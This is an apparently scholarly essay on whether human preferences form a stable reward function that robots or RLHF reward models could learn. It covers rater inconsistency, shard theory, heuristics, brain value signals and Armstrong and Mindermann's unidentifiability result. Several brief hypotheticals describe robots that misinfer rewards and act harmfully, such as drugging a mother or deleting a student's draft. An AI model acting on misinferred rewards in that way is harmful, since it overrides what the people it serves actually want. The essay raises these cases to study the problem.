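Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements and then scores new answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same answer twice, so most datasets cannot show how stable the judgements are.

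*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test, in which participants compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale also allowed. With so few people and pairs, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

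This inconsistency limits how accurately any reward model can predict a rater's answers. If a rater has a fixed preference and sometimes errs at random, 74 per cent agreement implies that she errs about 15 per cent of the time. Even a model with her exact θ would then correctly predict only about 85 per cent of her answers, and about 71 per cent of the "slightly better" ones. The model in the study reached 73 per cent on clear preferences.

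Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. When the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20 per cent of 683 cases. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, probably because she had no real preference about how a chatbot answers a routine greeting. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, less consistent raters also judged the requests less harmful, by 13 points on average. Averaging over many raters tends to cancel random errors but not a systematic difference like this one.

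Asking raters to confirm their choices may not establish what they prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and people failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected answer. They may have had a real preference and forgotten the unfamiliar text, but if a rater will defend either answer, her explanation cannot confirm which one she preferred.

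### How long could θ stay fixed?

A static θ is most plausible for clear-cut preferences, such as the easy kidney choices, over days or weeks. It may be a fair approximation over months or a few years for strong habits such as smoking and for broad attitudes to risk. It becomes a less safe assumption over longer periods, especially for the young and the old, because self-rated risk preference is most stable in middle age.

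Close decisions are less stable, but that matters little if the person values the options almost equally, because she loses little whichever she picks. This argument fails if she has a preferential gap, as Jane does in choosing a career.

A static θ is hardest to defend for exact trade-offs, such as how much extra money would make up for a given risk. People's answers vary so much between sessions and tasks that a robot shouldn't rely on a single measurement even for a short time. Averaging many answers may not solve this, because the answers may not vary around a stable value. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, it was not much more stable than the scores from the separate tasks. They suspect that the lotteries measure a passing state, in which case the robot would be averaging preferences that differed from one occasion to the next.

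## Are human values many context-dependent habits rather than one utility function?

A person's answers might differ between occasions because many separate influences guide her, and the occasion determines which are active. The best-known version of this idea among AI alignment researchers is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. If shard theory is right, a robot that learns a person's trade-offs in one setting may not know her trade-offs in another.

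### How shard theory works

Pope and Turner call each influence a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner's main example, which the later post *Shard Theory* retells, is a baby who enjoys juice:

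1. The baby happens to get some juice into her mouth, and the sugar triggers reward circuitry that she was born with.
2. The reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before it, such as grabbing at the pouch. Computer scientists call this step credit assignment.
3. The strengthened thoughts come more easily in similar situations, so she reaches for the next pouch she sees.
4. As she learns more about the world, rewards strengthen longer chains of thought, such as moving around to look for the pouch or picturing where it might be. Now the thought of juice in the next room can set her off as well as the sight of it.
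5. Other rewards build other shards. When a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, grow into a friendship shard.
6. When several shards are active at once, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, and she follows the plan with the most support.

Having many shards does not by itself rule out a utility function, since everyone wants more than one thing. The difference lies in how the shards combine. Pope and Turner gave no formula, but a simple version would be

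support for plan x in context c = Σ aᵢ(c) · uᵢ(x)

where uᵢ(x) is how strongly shard i favours the plan and aᵢ(c) is how active that shard is in the context. If the activations never changed, this sum would be an ordinary utility function with several terms.

Suppose a child's juice shard gives 4 points to drinking juice and her friendship shard gives 3 points to playing with a friend. In the kitchen, the juice shard is fully active and the friendship shard is half active, so juice scores 4 and playing scores 1.5. In the park, the juice shard is a quarter active and the friendship shard is fully active, so juice scores 1 and playing scores 3. A robot that had watched the child only in the kitchen would interrupt her game in the park to bring her juice.

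### Rules of thumb and separate scales

Psychologists had described choice without a single scale of value long before shard theory. Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study simple heuristics argue that people often use rules of thumb that ignore much of the available information. One example is the priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time. For gambles that involve only gains, it works as follows:

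1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst outcome. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger prize.

Someone who uses this rule takes 3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, because the worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing. But she takes a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Both of these gambles can pay nothing, and the chances of that, 80 and 75 per cent, are too close to matter, so she picks the larger prize. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants made the same two choices. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, cite the rule as evidence that a theory of choice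 does not need to include values.

The rule also produces the loop of preferences that Tversky looked for in 1969, because the chance of winning differed by about 4 percentage points between neighbouring gambles in his set and by about 17 between the first and last. In tests, very few people reliably chose in that loop, which means few people strictly follow the rule.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale of value and compare things only by some particular standard, called a covering value. Suppose a university is choosing between two researchers. One is widely cited, but her students rate her teaching 4 out of 10. The other has fewer citations and a teaching score of 7. The university can say who is better at research and who is better at teaching, but in Walasek and Brown's view there is no further scale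 of "academic quality" on which the first researcher's extra citations could outweigh her lower teaching score.

The weight someone gives a feature then depends on which covering value applies. Extraversion might matter more than conscientiousness when the university wants a teacher, and less when it wants a researcher. As in shard theory, what counts depends on context, but Walasek and Brown don't claim that reinforcement created the covering values.

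If two standards share no scale, the size of a difference on one of them is no help in comparing it with a difference on the other, so a chooser can use only the rankings. Walasek and Brown show where this leads with three apartments:

| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | best | second | worst |
| Rent | worst | best | second |
| Size | second | worst | best |

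Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who prefers whichever apartment wins on more standards therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining several people's rankings can avoid all such problems, and Walasek and Brown apply his result to the standards one person uses to choose.

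But people seem to respond to the size of differences. A rule that counted wins would treat a rent that is £5 lower the same as one that is £500 lower. Walasek and Brown discuss an objection from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. The treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000, and she accepts it without hesitation, which looks like a trade-off between two very different goods. They reply that a rule that makes no trade-offs could lead to the same choice. That is true of a single choice, but if she became steadily less willing as the risk rose, such a rule would have a harder time explaining it. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that they cannot prove there is no common scale, but they argue that many puzzling inconsistencies are easier to understand without one.

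### Does the brain put everything on one scale?

Recordings from monkeys' brains seem to show the common scale that Walasek and Brown reject. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded neurons in a region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between drinks. The researchers inferred the drinks' values from the monkeys' choices, as Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains. If a monkey is equally likely to take one unit of grape juice or three units of apple juice, a unit of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a unit of apple juice. Some neurons tracked the value of a drink on offer, and others tracked the value of the drink the monkey chose, whichever kind it was. Their responses did not depend on whether a drink appeared on the left or the right.

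Later experiments suggest that such signals help cause choices. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, electrical stimulation has shown a causal link between the offer values in this region and what animals choose. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off a similar area in mice. The animals then chose less consistently, and the rates at which they traded one juice for another shifted erratically.

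Other results point the other way. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports what its title states, though for a different part of the region. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can manage without the region when they have directly experienced how good the options are. They think the region represents the structure of a task, including value only when it helps predict what will happen.

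Hayden and Niv object more generally that researchers infer an option's value from an animal's choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value, including attention, vigour and the identity of the drink. They also point out that in an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a drink when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which looks like a comparison between the options rather than a separate value for each. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* offers a partial answer. Neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on offer, but the monkeys' preferences did not shift when the range changed, so the brain must correct for the adjustment before the monkey chooses.

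Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons encode value on a common scale. If neurons do, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

An assistance game doesn't need the brain to have a common scale, and finding one would not be enough, since neurons that compare juices in one experiment may compare them differently elsewhere. A bigger problem for θ is Hayden and Niv's alternative account, in which the brain learns what to do without learning how much each outcome is worth. They describe a learner whose four possible actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It can end up always taking the third, with tendencies to take the four actions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This behaviour is optimal, but the tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that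 the second is better than the first.

People sometimes behave as if they learn in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair. A robot that watched only this final choice would conclude that they preferred a chance of losing to a chance of winning.

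### Why the dopamine signal is not the reward function

Neuroscientists often speak of dopamine as the brain's reward signal, so it might seem that a machine could read θ from it. But in the standard account, which grew out of recordings from monkeys in the 1990s, dopamine neurons signal how far things turn out better or worse than expected. In symbols, the signal is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the forecast of total future reward and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice, that the juice has a reward of 1, and that γ is 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. Once it has learned what the light means, the light raises its forecast from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is −1. The same juice can therefore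 come with a signal of 1 or 0. A machine that maximised δ would keep arranging pleasant surprises and would see no merit in reliably supplying what the person wants.

The forecast V is also the wrong target, because it combines how much outcomes are worth to a person with what she expects to happen. It can change when she moves to a new city even if she cares about the same things. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala nevertheless proposed defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, because he thought the usual concept of preference was inadequate. This may describe how people's values feel and develop, but a robot would still have to separate what a person cares about from what she expects.

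That leaves r, the closest counterpart to the reward in an assistance game. But Pope and Turner argue that reward shapes what people come to care about without itself being what they care about. A mother may have come to love her child through thousands of rewarding moments. A machine that maximised r would give her a drug that produced the same reward while the child came to harm, even though she would presumably refuse it.

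### How well do utility models predict choices?

If people lack a single scale of value, a model that gives each option one fixed value should predict their choices less well than a model that lets an option's value depend on the alternatives. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested this with choices13k, a dataset of more than 13,000 choices between gambles, collected from online workers. A well-known earlier dataset had 150.

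Researchers trained a series of neural networks to predict how people choose between two gambles, giving each network more freedom than the last. One learned the best possible utility function for money, without assuming its shape, and multiplied each utility by its probability. Another also learned how to weight the probabilities, as prospect theory does. The freest could use any information about both gambles, so the value of one could depend on the other. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that this network beat every existing psychological theory on the full dataset. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* reports that the analysis also led to a new theory, in which people use a mixture of existing strategies that depends on details such as the largest prize and how much the outcomes vary.

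Simple formulas still predict choices well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for short formulas that fit about 9,000 of the choices. A prospect-theory formula predicted people's preferences with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.33 per cent for the neural network version of prospect theory. The best formula also assigned prospect-theory values to the outcomes, but compared the gambles only on each one's advantages. So for gambles, a fixed value for each option captures most of what is predictable, although the remaining errors are systematic.

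The dataset may exaggerate those errors. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found signs that the online workers chose more randomly than people in laboratories, and a flexible network would learn that extra randomness too. Peterson and colleagues also predicted the share of people who chose each gamble. Some of the context dependence could therefore come from differences between people, as in the snack experiment, where pooled choices formed a loop.

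The Centaur model covers a much wider range of behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). When tested on participants whose data it had not been trained on, it assigned an average probability of about 64 per cent to the responses they actually gave, compared with about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. It did better than those models in all but one of the experiments compared.

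Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to study how people choose between two products that four experts have rated as good or bad. The original researchers had considered three rules: choose the product with the higher sum of ratings, weighted by expert; choose the one with more positive ratings; or follow the most reliable expert who prefers one of the products. Binz and colleagues found that a mixture of the last two rules predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and concluded that people combine heuristics instead of computing a weighted sum.

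However, a mixture of heuristics can be equivalent to a single utility function. Binz and colleagues wrote each rule as a set of weights on the four experts. Counting gives them weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and following the best expert gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the first outweighs the other three together. Someone who scores each product by averaging the two rules equally is using weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Her score is an ordinary weighted sum, with different weights from those in the model that Binz and colleagues rejected.

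Predicting people's choices well also does not show how they make them. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's next choice well but is poor at producing human-like behaviour when it makes all the choices itself, even on a task where Binz and colleagues had found that it resembled people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finds that the size of such models does not limit their accuracy on experiments like those in their training data, and notes that the models do not explain how people make choices. A flexible model's success therefore counts against the simplest utility models, but it is not evidence that people have shards.

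### Putting the context into the state

A defender of assistance games can accept that people's trade-offs depend on context and reply that the reward function may depend on it too. If the state records whether the child is in the kitchen or the park, a single θ can assign juice a higher value for her in the kitchen.

This reply always works. Let P(x | c) be how often a person picks option x in context c, and set the reward to

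r(x, c) = ln P(x | c) / β

Putting this reward into the Boltzmann formula gives back exactly P(x | c), because the exponential cancels the logarithm. An option that she never picks needs an extremely low reward. Any behaviour fits, including random behaviour, so a perfect fit is no evidence that she has a reward function. Hayden and Niv make the same point about value in the brain. If the value of an apple can depend on whatever the person has just eaten, chosen or looked at, then the concept of value adds nothing to the explanation those recent events already provide.

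If a person's values depend on context, her choices in new situations are harder for the robot to predict. Suppose she chooses between juice, milk and water, and each situation has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether she is alone and whether she has just eaten. That makes 1,024 possible contexts. Only the differences between rewards affect her choices, so describing her preferences among the three drinks takes two numbers per context, or 2,048 in total.

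| What the designer assumes | Numbers the robot must learn |
|---|---|
| The drinks have the same values in every context | 2 |
| Each feature changes the values by a fixed amount | 22 |
| The values in each context are unrelated | 2,048 |

In the last case, each new context adds two numbers that earlier observations don't determine. After watching a thousand choices in the kitchen, the robot would still have the same beliefs about the park that its designer gave it at the start. To learn about the park from the kitchen, it needs an assumption that connects them, such as the one in the middle row. Another such assumption is that people have a small number of shards whose activation varies by context. Either could be false, and adding contexts to the state doesn't show which one is true.

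The number of contexts grows even faster if an option's value can depend on the other options. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more. If an option could have a different value in every menu, the robot would need 5,110 values instead of 10. In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) make this problem manageable by building assumptions about how menus affect values into their neural networks.

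A person's choices within each context also don't show whether she is better off in one context than another. Adding 100 to every reward in the park would leave all her choices there unchanged, but it would give a robot a strong reason to take her to the park. Her decision to go to the park is some evidence that she is better off there, but if she makes it in the kitchen, it reflects the influences active in the kitchen.

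The context must also be something the robot can observe, because in an assistance game both players see the state. Hunger and thirst fit the reply well. They recur every day, they affect choices in regular ways, and a robot can usually tell when someone last ate. A passing mood or the memory of an earlier question fits much less well. Whether one reward function is a useful description therefore depends on how many contexts matter to a person and how regular their effects are. The research on gambles is encouraging, but gambles in an experiment differ from one another far less than the situations where someone might want help.

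### Objections to shard theory

The most common objection to shard theory's account of where values come from is the evidence that many traits are partly inherited. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out nearly random and learn from experience. They argue that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death, for example, because each brain has to learn the concept of death, and genes cannot locate that concept in the brain. But a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on twins found that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between people in the average trait, and that the home they grew up in usually mattered little. Political attitudes are about 40 per cent heritable. Critics also reply that genes build hearts and eyes without needing access to the finished organ.

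These findings are compatible with a weaker version of the theory. Mathematical ability is heritable too, although genes don't encode algebra. Genes could affect how strongly people respond to a smile or a threat, so that the same events lead them to develop different values. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope accepted that genes specify some circuits directly but said that they contain little information about behaviour. Reinforcement is also unlikely to explain all learning. Rigoli (2025) argues in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that people also acquire values by imitating others, which makes their values slower to change when society does.

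The origin of values doesn't settle whether one θ can describe them, because inherited drives could be just as numerous and context-dependent as learned habits.

Shard theory is also hard to test. Pope and Turner do not say how to count a person's shards or measure their strength, and the theory implies that both depend on her whole history of rewards. Without those details, almost any choice can be attributed to some active shard. A utility function that can depend on any feature of the context has the same weakness.

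A further objection is that people are more than collections of habits. They can change their behavior because an argument convinced them, and they can plan for situations in which they have never received a reward. *Broad Picture of Human Values* tries to combine this with shard theory. It describes a person as a planner who looks for plans that best satisfy her weighted shards as a whole. On this view, competing influences combine into something like a utility function, though the planner can often extend a habit to new situations in more than one reasonable way.

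A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives this idea some support. If each shard and the person as a whole have coherent preferences over gambles, and the person is indifferent between two options whenever every shard is, then her utility function is a weighted sum of the shards' utility functions. This avoids Arrow's problem because it uses the strength of each shard's preferences, not only their order. But the theorem assumes that the person is coherent, which is the point in dispute, and a habit of reaching for a juice pouch may not be a preference over gambles at all. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights.

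The disadvantages of inconsistency could push a person's shards towards fixed weights, because someone whose shards keep counteracting each other gets less of everything. Walasek and Brown doubt that these disadvantages are large, since there is little evidence that incoherent choices make people poorer, unhealthier or less happy. In the Dutch study of budget decisions, more consistent people did have more household wealth, though this correlation does not show that consistency made them richer. Any pressure towards consistency should be strongest for trade-offs that people face often and whose results they soon see, such as in the weekly shopping, and much weaker for decisions that most people make only a few times, such as choosing a career or a medical treatment.

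## Can behaviour reveal a reward function when people make mistakes?

Suppose a person has a reward function, with one set of trade-offs that holds in every context. A robot still has to infer it from her behaviour, which also depends on how well she pursues what she wants. If the robot doesn't know what kinds of mistakes she makes, it can watch her forever without learning her reward function.

### Ambiguity that more watching can cure

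Even if a person never makes mistakes, her choices don't fully determine her reward function, but part of this ambiguity is harmless. Like utilities, rewards have an arbitrary unit, so doubling every reward does not change which course of action is best. If her choices instead follow the Boltzmann formula, doubling her rewards and halving β, the number that measures her rationality, gives exactly the same choice probabilities.

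A less obvious ambiguity comes from moving rewards between steps. Suppose a woman walks from home to the street and from the street to a café, where she gets a reward of 10 for drinking coffee. Nothing else gives her any reward. A different reward function also gives her 10 for the coffee, but adds 4 when she leaves home and subtracts 4 when she leaves the street in either direction. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, every trip that ends at the café or back at home has the same total under both functions, so she would behave identically. Computer scientists call this change potential shaping.

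In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which reward functions each kind of evidence fails to separate. For most kinds, the ambiguity is harmless if the robot acts in the environment where it learned, but it can cause harm if the environment changes. If roadworks send the woman back home every time she steps outside, the second function gives a reward of 4 for each attempt and never subtracts it, so a robot that maximised it would send her out again and again.

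Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a robot can identify someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. But the proof assumes that the robot knows how she turns her rewards into choices.

### Three explanations for one order of coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. To make the robot's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it only has to work out which planner and reward function produced this behaviour.

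Consider a woman who can order coffee or tea every morning and always orders coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational coffee lover | 1 | −1 | takes the drink with the higher reward | coffee |
| Perverse coffee hater | −1 | 1 | takes the drink with the lower reward | tea |
| Person acting by rote | 0 | 0 | orders coffee whatever the rewards are | either |

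Watching her order coffee for another thousand mornings, or in other cafés, would not help the robot choose between the explanations, because each one can account for whatever she orders.

The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the behaviour. The person who acts by rote could therefore have a reward function that values only hot chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

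They measure the possible loss from this ambiguity as regret, which is the reward that the best course of action would have earned minus the reward that the robot's actions did earn. In the coffee example, the largest possible regret is 2, for bringing tea to the coffee lover or coffee to the coffee hater. If the robot brings coffee with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) for the coffee lover and 2q for the coffee hater. These add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly 1, which is the lowest worst-case expected regret the robot can achieve.

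The same holds in general, by a theorem Tom Everitt and colleagues proved about corrupted reward signals. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any behaviour under any reward function. This is a worst-case bound. A robot that thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that she was a perverse coffee hater would bring coffee and expect almost no regret, but it could not learn that probability from watching her.

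### Why simple explanations are not enough

The coffee hater is a ridiculous explanation, and it seems that a preference for simple explanations should rule her out. Scientists use this principle, known as Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and then argue as follows:

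1. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the behaviour. A program for the simplest explanation therefore needs only a few more lines to become a program for the behaviour.
2. Three crude explanations need only a few more lines than the behaviour itself. She wants nothing and acts by rote, or she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, or she wants to avoid exactly what she does and always picks the worst option.
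3. The crude explanations are therefore almost as short as the simplest explanation that exists.
4. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, which reverses the sign of every reward and makes the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones.

The crude explanations match the rows of the coffee table. The coffee lover's explanation seems sensible in a single café but is absurd when applied to a whole life. If she once puts salt in her coffee because she mistakes it for sugar, the explanation implies that she wanted salt that day.

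The proof of these four steps holds for any programming language in which operations such as "reverse the sign" and "pick the highest" take little code to write. Without this condition, someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is written as the single symbol 0.

The researchers also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the crude ones. It has to state how strong each of her biases is in each situation, such as how far an arbitrary number shifts what she would pay for wine, and whether it shifts what she would pay for chocolate by more. Her behaviour alone doesn't settle these details, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some defend the Allais choices as rational and others don't, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The researchers add that philosophers and economists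 have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences, without success. They cannot make the claim precise, because a formal definition of a sensible explanation would probably solve the original problem.

A lot depends on this unproved claim. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, so a ten-bit difference changes it by a factor of about 1,000. The proved steps allow the sensible explanation to be a few bits shorter than the crude ones. It is much less probable than they are only if it needs many facts that the behaviour doesn't contain, which seems likely given how detailed human biases are. The mirror image is a problem even if the claim is false, because it is always about as long as the sensible explanation.

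Other definitions of simplicity run into similar trouble. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the crude explanations, because acting by rote takes no longer to compute than the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not rule them out either, because a crude explanation can meet this condition by treating some of a person's choices as rote and the rest as exactly what they wanted.

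### Building in known mistakes

The theorem allows any planner, including ones that nobody believes a person could have. A robot could instead consider only planners with biases that psychologists have documented. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever they can have soon. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so a person who plans to wait for the $110 will change her mind on the thirtieth day.

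In one example, a simulated person walks to lunch three times. She eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, when she takes a long detour that avoids passing a donut shop. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise infers that she prefers donuts. A model with hyperbolic discounting can explain the detour as a way to avoid temptation, and gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also judged that she prefers the café. Both figures are near 50 per cent, so the match mostly shows that her preference was hard to infer from these trips.

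The model classifies the donuts as a lapse because the researchers put the pull of nearby food into the planner. They could instead have put it into the reward function, as a real desire for donuts that grows as she gets closer, and the model would have fitted the three trips just as well. The researchers accept that human judgement is a provisional standard and call for alternatives to it.

Choosing which bias to attribute to a person is also difficult. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A robot that attributed her late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys them and delete the draft so that she could write it again.

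The same difficulty arises when people rate a language model's answers. Some methods give less weight to ratings in situations where people tend to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discounts ratings from people who avoided the bias.

### When mistakes are informative

If the robot does know how a person goes wrong, it can learn more from her mistakes than from perfect choices. Suppose she values coffee over tea by either 1 or 3 units of reward. If she never makes mistakes, she always orders coffee in either case. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she orders coffee 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so the robot can infer how strongly she prefers coffee from how often she orders it. But if the robot doesn't know β, it loses this advantage, because a difference of 1 with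 β = 3 also gives 95 per cent.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether a robot could learn a reward function from simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. For every kind of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, there was some strength at which a robot that knew the bias and had enough data learned more about the reward function than it did from a rational person.

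In one driving example, a robot had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching her gave the robot roughly enough information to narrow the four possibilities to two.

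A robot that knew the type of a person's bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. That assumption sometimes left the robot worse informed than if it had learned nothing.

All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers would already have to know a real person's reward function to check whether a robot had inferred it correctly. They could learn it only from what she does or says, and they would need to know her biases to interpret that.

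### Learning the mistakes from data

A robot might instead learn a person's planner along with her rewards. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that could imitate many kinds of planning. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, because a person who always seeks high rewards can still look identical to one who always seeks low rewards. So they also assumed either that she is close to rational or that the robot already knows her rewards in some tasks.

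They simulated people moving around small grids to find rewards, some with biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. The robot then planned its own route using the rewards it had inferred. On average, it earned about 86 per cent of the maximum reward under the first assumption and 90 per cent under the second. It earned 80 per cent when it assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational and 67 per cent when it assumed everyone was perfectly rational. These comparisons all used neural networks, which plan only approximately. When the simulated person really was rational, the robot earned 98 per cent with an exact planner and about 87 per cent with the networks that learned how the person planned. Approximate planning therefore reduced the reward by more than learning the biases usually increased it.

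When the researchers dropped the assumption that the person was close to rational and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the robot became better at predicting behaviour in new grids. For the rational person, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with at most 64 per cent for the other methods. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. As the theorem allows, the robot predicted behaviour well but inferred rewards that were nearly useless for helping the person.

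It is realistic to know someone's rewards in tasks where the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. This assumption let the researchers infer the servers' beliefs about where to aim, and they concluded that mistaken beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. Choosing a career has no such obvious goal. To infer what someone wants from her career, a robot that learned how she plans in tennis would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in both, although people may well have different biases in different areas of life.

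### Assuming that people think efficiently

Resource rationality, an idea from cognitive science, replaces a list of biases with one principle, that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. Many biases are then side effects of sensible shortcuts. A chess player usually loses because her thinking power is limited, and we don't infer that she wanted to lose. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies this approach to inferring people's biases from their behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) deals with a related limit, which is that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has yet been done on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

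In the coffee example, the principle rules out the perverse coffee hater, because finding the worst drink takes as much thought as finding the best one, so her planner saves no effort. But it does not rule out the person who wants nothing. If all drinks are worth the same to her, ordering by rote is the most efficient thing she can do. The principle also requires an independent measure of people's limits, because if the designer can choose them freely, almost any behaviour could be the best possible for somebody with those limits.

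Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different objection. Many biases may have been efficient in the environments where humans evolved but less so in modern ones. Explaining them this way would require reconstructing those environments, which seems extremely hard. It would also assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. This is false, since people who use contraception, for example, aren't mistaken about what they want.

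### Borrowing human judgement

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to robots, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern how to settle conflicts, such as the view that moral values matter more than tastes. According to the paper, a complete list would be too complicated to write by hand.

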